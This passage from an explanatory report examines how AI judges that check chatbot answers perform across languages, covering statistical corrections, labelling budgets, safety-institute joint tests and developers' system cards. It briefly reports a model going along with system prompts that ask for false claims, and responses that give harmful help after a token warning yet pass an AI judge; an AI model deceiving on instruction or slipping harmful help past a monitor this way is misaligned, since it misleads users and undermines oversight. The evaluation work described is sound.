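The correction is least reliable in the languages where the check is least accurate. Its denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when this denominator is small. In the tests by Sheth and colleagues, Qwen3-235B had a balanced accuracy of 77.9% on Spanish summaries and 54.7% on Amharic ones, which gives denominators of about 0.56 and 0.09. A one-point error in the flagged rate therefore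 becomes an error of about 2 points in Spanish and almost 11 in Amharic.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative result whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false alarm rate. If the check in the example flagged 8% of answers in the second language, the result would be −3%. That could be due to chance in a small sample, or because the specificity measured earlier no longer holds.

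A check that flags nothing is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI judges of agents that carry out transactions, and the judges missed most of the defects. The paper estimates that if such a judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. This is only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because the researchers measured sensitivity per type of failure, not per turn of the conversation. The paper also concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. That is slightly overstated for large samples but fair for small ones. If ten of 50 answers are unsupported and a check has a 20% chance of catching each one, it will miss all ten about 11% of the time.

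The correction also assumes that the check errs at the same rates on the calibration set as on everything else it labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies heavily on this assumption and lists it as a limitation. Its researchers measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, then used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It is a much bolder assumption that error rates measured in English also hold for Hindi answers. Even within Hindi, the rates can change if the kinds of error change, because a judge that catches most invented facts may still miss most shifts of nuance.

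### How many labels does each language need?

To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.8 to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, developers need

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

confirmed unsupported answers. If 10% of answers are unsupported, people have to label about 2,460 random answers to find that many. At five minutes per answer, this takes one person about 205 hours per language. For the 24 official languages of the European Union it comes to some 59,000 answers. Labelling only the answers that the check has flagged would be quicker, but it would reveal nothing about the ones it missed.

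The "unsupported" labels need to be confirmed because even slightly careless annotators can make a check look bad in their language. Suppose annotators recognise every unsupported answer but also mark 3% of the supported ones as unsupported by mistake. Out of 1,000 answers with 100 unsupported, they will label 127 as unsupported. The English check in the example flags 90 of the 100 unsupported answers and about 3 of the 27 mislabelled ones, so its measured sensitivity is 0.73 instead of 0.9. A second annotator should therefore review every answer that the first one rejects.

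Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because a random sample contains plenty of supported answers, and it also affects the corrected rate more. In the second language, an error of 5 points in sensitivity can move the 20% estimate as low as 18.5% or as high as 21.8%, while an error of only 3 points in specificity can move it as low as 15.8% or as high as 23.8%.

A developer who only wants to know how often the chatbot's Hindi answers lack support doesn't need the correction. Labelling 246 random answers by hand would estimate a rate of 20% to within 5 points. Calibrating a check is worthwhile when the developer reuses the result for many chatbots or over many months. Reusing it requires the judge's error rates to stay the same whichever model wrote the answers, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance.

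The same paper describes an alternative, PPI++, which avoids this assumption by using a fresh labelled sample for each model:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ sets how much the check's verdicts count, and its value is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find that 18% of 250 Hindi answers are unsupported, and the check flags 20% of the same 250 but 22% of all Hindi answers. With λ at 1, the estimate is 18 + (22 − 20), or 20%. If the check is useless in Hindi, λ should be close to 0, which leaves the estimate near the human figure of 18%.

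Finding out that a check is bad takes far fewer labels than measuring how bad it is. A developer could collect 50 confirmed unsupported answers in each language and accept the check for that language if it flags at least 41 of them. A check that catches 90% of unsupported answers would fail this test about 2% of the time, and one that catches 70% would pass about 4% of the time. If 10% of answers are unsupported, finding 50 of them means labelling about 500 answers.

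### Setting a threshold for each language

If the check scores each answer, developers can remove some of the differences between languages by setting a separate threshold for each language. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the check flags answers that score below the threshold.

| Scores in the language | Average, supported | Average, unsupported | Threshold | Supported answers passed | Unsupported answers flagged |
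|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | −1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| All scores lower | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 69% | 93% |
| All scores lower | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| Closer together | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Closer together | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 84% |

If all scores in the second language are lower by the same amount, a new threshold restores the English error rates. If the check is also worse at separating good answers from bad ones, no threshold can do that, and the developer has to choose which kind of error to allow more of. Keeping sensitivity at 84% catches the same share of unsupported answers as in English but blocks half of the good answers in the second language. Keeping specificity at 84% keeps false alarms at the English rate but lets more unsupported answers through.

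The worst choice would be to set thresholds so that the check flags the same share of answers in every language. In languages where a chatbot makes more errors, more of them would then get past the check.

Thresholds also reflect the habits of the annotators whose labels the developer tunes them on. Shared anchor items, like the vignettes described earlier, can reveal differences in these habits. If Hindi annotators reject more of the anchors than English annotators do, a threshold tuned on the Hindi labels will be stricter, even if the check handles both languages equally well. That may be right for a product used in India, but in a published comparison of Hindi and English error rates it would mix up the chatbot's errors with the annotators' standards, so the comparison should use one standard or report results under both.

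After launch, a developer can also run the anchors through the check again whenever the underlying model changes. If the old version flagged 43 of 50 unsupported Telugu anchors and the new one flags 34, the old calibration is out of date. For this to work, the anchors have to stay out of training data. Some should come from texts first written in Telugu, so that the test doesn't consist only of translations.

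### What the safety institutes tested

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and work together in an international network. According to Singapore AISI, the network's first pilot included a reading test with unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), to see whether a model would make up answers, and a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The reading test is in English, so the pilot measured hallucination separately from performance in other languages.

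The network's next exercise, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). An AI judge labelled every response acceptable or unacceptable, and people from the institutes then did the same.

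This test covers safety, gives the judge no source text to check, and does not measure what the models believed. It is still the best public evidence of how governments handle an AI judge across languages. Like a grounding check, the judge has to apply a written standard to text in a language its developers may have tested little.

Human labelers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model is which. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with only about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

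The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed on 5% or less. This order does not follow the amount of training text, which is far greater for Japanese than for Kiswahili. The differences may partly reflect what each institute tested. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English set that included them, and the Cantonese set did not include any. In English, privacy prompts caused the most disagreement.

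A disagreement rate does not show whether the judge accepted bad responses or rejected good ones. Annotators rejected about 21% of responses, averaged across both models. If they rejected the same share in Japanese, a disagreement rate of 18.9% could mean that the judge caught less than a tenth of the bad responses, or that it caught all of them but also rejected many good ones. Even a 5% rate could mean that it missed a quarter of the bad ones. The written comments suggest that misses were common. Disagreements usually arose when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which the judge often accepted. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the judge passed an answer with practical instructions because it included a "warning", and the human annotator rejected it.

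Annotators may also have been stricter in Japan than in Kenya. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the cases where verdicts differed between English and another language to real differences in what the models wrote. But each institute labelled only one to three languages, most languages had few annotators, and there was little cross-checking. The researchers recommend blind labelling for future exercises. If annotators in this one could see the judge's verdicts, they probably agreed with the judge more often than they otherwise would have.

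The language chapters also contain problems that no threshold can fix. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because Eliot's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. The Canadian team also found that the judge was too confident about whether an unfamiliar poem was fictional. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid an impolite direct "no", so a judge that looks for explicit refusals could miss indirect ones. Some Telugu responses were gibberish. Annotators got a "not applicable" label for such cases during the exercise, because an incomprehensible answer is harmless but gives little evidence that the model is safe.

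Native speakers labelled the responses but had limited influence over what the labels meant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) classes the exercise as "extractive collaboration" from Kenya's point of view. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the Kiswahili chapter. Singapore chose the models, ran them on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide, and the records show no right for Kenya to repeat the evaluation. The criticism seems a little harsh, because the institutes discussed the harm categories and refined the definitions together, and a common guide makes results comparable across the ten languages. However, if the guide fits Kiswahili badly, the people best placed to notice had no way to test an alternative.

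The network has also run a joint exercise on AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. The model judging an agent can work in a different language from the agent. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of the judge's language by having six models judge the same software projects in five languages. The code is identical every time, so differences in the verdicts can't come from harder or badly translated answers.

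### What developers publish

Before releasing a model, large developers publish a system card, a document that describes their tests of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a different number of languages for each kind of test:

| Test | Languages | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 7 | 94.67% harmless responses without a system prompt, 99.53% on claude.ai |
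| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 7 | 0% refused without a system prompt, 0.34% on claude.ai |
| Exam questions (Global MMLU) | 42 | 94.0% correct |
| Questions on Indian languages and culture (MILU) | 11 | 93.0% correct |
| Factual questions from memory (AA-Omniscience) | No breakdown | Net score of 0.57 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | No breakdown | Lower than other Claude models since April |

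Anthropic reports one combined rate for the seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian), which can hide a weak result in one of them. If the languages have equal weight, a rate of 94.67% could mean 96% harmless responses in six languages and 86.7% in the seventh, which would then have more than three times as many harmful responses as each of the others. The average over 42 languages can hide an even weaker result, since 70% in one language and 94.6% in each of the rest would still give 94.0%.

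The 904 prompts in the public set of MASK, an honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, are in English. Mythos 5.1 went along with system prompts that asked for false claims more often than its recent predecessors did. Nothing in the card indicates whether a system prompt in Hindi would have the same effect.

Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a multilingual hallucination test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card. The test used factual questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. The other 32.7% of its answers were correct, so when it committed to an answer, it was wrong about 27% of the time. The honesty section of the September card doesn't include this test. Anthropic has since released a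 newer version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents its tests with challenging prompts by type of harm. The Next Web (2026) reports a single hallucination rate for Astra, 4.2%, down from 12.2% for the previous model. If nine tenths of the test questions were in English, with a rate of 3%, and the rest were in other languages, with a rate of 15%, the overall rate would also be 4.2%.

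Legal duties have not yet led Anthropic to report results for each language separately. Its card mentions a compliance framework for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it still pools the results for the seven languages. A table with seven rows would take almost no extra work, since Anthropic must already have the separate results. Developers could also say in which languages people had checked the automatic grading, as the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings ...* asks authors to do.

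### A legal duty to report by language

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires another industry to report by language. Very large online platforms and search engines must publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. Article 42, as quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), also requires them to report the moderators' "qualifications and linguistic expertise" and the training they receive.

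The duty extends to software, as the European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the things transparency reports should contain. Under an instruction quoted by Checkstep, which sells moderation software, platforms calculating accuracy for each language count a violation only if it concerns the text or audio. A forbidden image with a Polish caption therefore does not count towards accuracy in Polish.

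Early transparency reports were hard to compare, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates. Platforms had to publish their first reports using these templates by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Very large platforms report twice a year.

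*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combines the moderator counts in these disclosures from YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn with estimates of how much people post in each language. The smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. Headcounts alone could not have shown this difference relative to content, because a language with a tenth of the moderators may also have a tenth of the posts.

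Accuracy by language can mislead, because most posts break no rules and a filter that removes nothing would still score well. A platform that estimates errors from successful appeals counts posts removed by mistake but misses harmful posts that stayed up, since nobody appeals those. An equivalent rule for AI systems would have to require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and the number of labelled answers behind each. The existing duty covers content moderation, not whether a chatbot's Latvian answers match their sources.

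### English checks with translation, or native labels?

Some developers will conclude they can keep one English check and translate where necessary, and the argument for this has become stronger. A model that answers 94% of exam questions correctly across 42 languages is unlikely to misread an ordinary Hindi paragraph. The verifier studies found gaps of only 2 or 3 points for the major languages, and translating into English helped in some languages where models were weak. A single check also applies the same standard to every language, while native labels reflect the habits of the few people a developer managed to hire. In some subjects, the strongest models may already be more reliable than a hired annotator.

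The opposing view, that every language needs labels from its own speakers, rests partly on the failures described earlier, such as Qwen3-235B performing near chance in Amharic. Better models could reduce those failures. The joint test supports the view in a way that depends less on the model. The judge and people disagreed most in Japanese, a well-resourced language, so a developer who had saved money by labelling only low-resource languages would have missed this disagreement. A better translator would not have helped with the prompt about Eliot, because the right label depended on Canadian law.

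To confirm that a translated English check works in Amharic, a developer has to compare its verdicts with those of people who read Amharic. Agreement between two AI judges is not enough, because they may share a weakness. Even a developer who expects the English check to work therefore needs labels from native speakers at least once per language, and again when a change of model breaks the old calibration. High exam scores do not remove this need, because exams measure a model's knowledge, while a check has to detect small differences between two texts.

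The number of labels worth paying for depends on how people use the verdicts. A team comparing two versions of a chatbot during development can reasonably use an English check with translation, since a check that errs in the same way on both versions will often still pick the better one. It can also reasonably use that check to choose which answers a human reviewer reads first, provided the reviewer also reads some that the check passed. For a product in a major language where mistakes do little harm, the test with 50 unsupported answers is probably enough.

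A check that blocks answers automatically, or lets medical advice through without a human reader, needs measured error rates and a separate threshold for each language it serves. Any published claim that a system is equally honest in two languages needs them too, because without them the difference between 10% and 20% in the opening example would go unnoticed. For these uses, 246 confirmed unsupported answers per language is a reasonable minimum. If a developer cannot find enough Amharic speakers to label them, it can still offer the chatbot in Amharic, but it should tell users that it has not measured how many unsupported answers the check misses.
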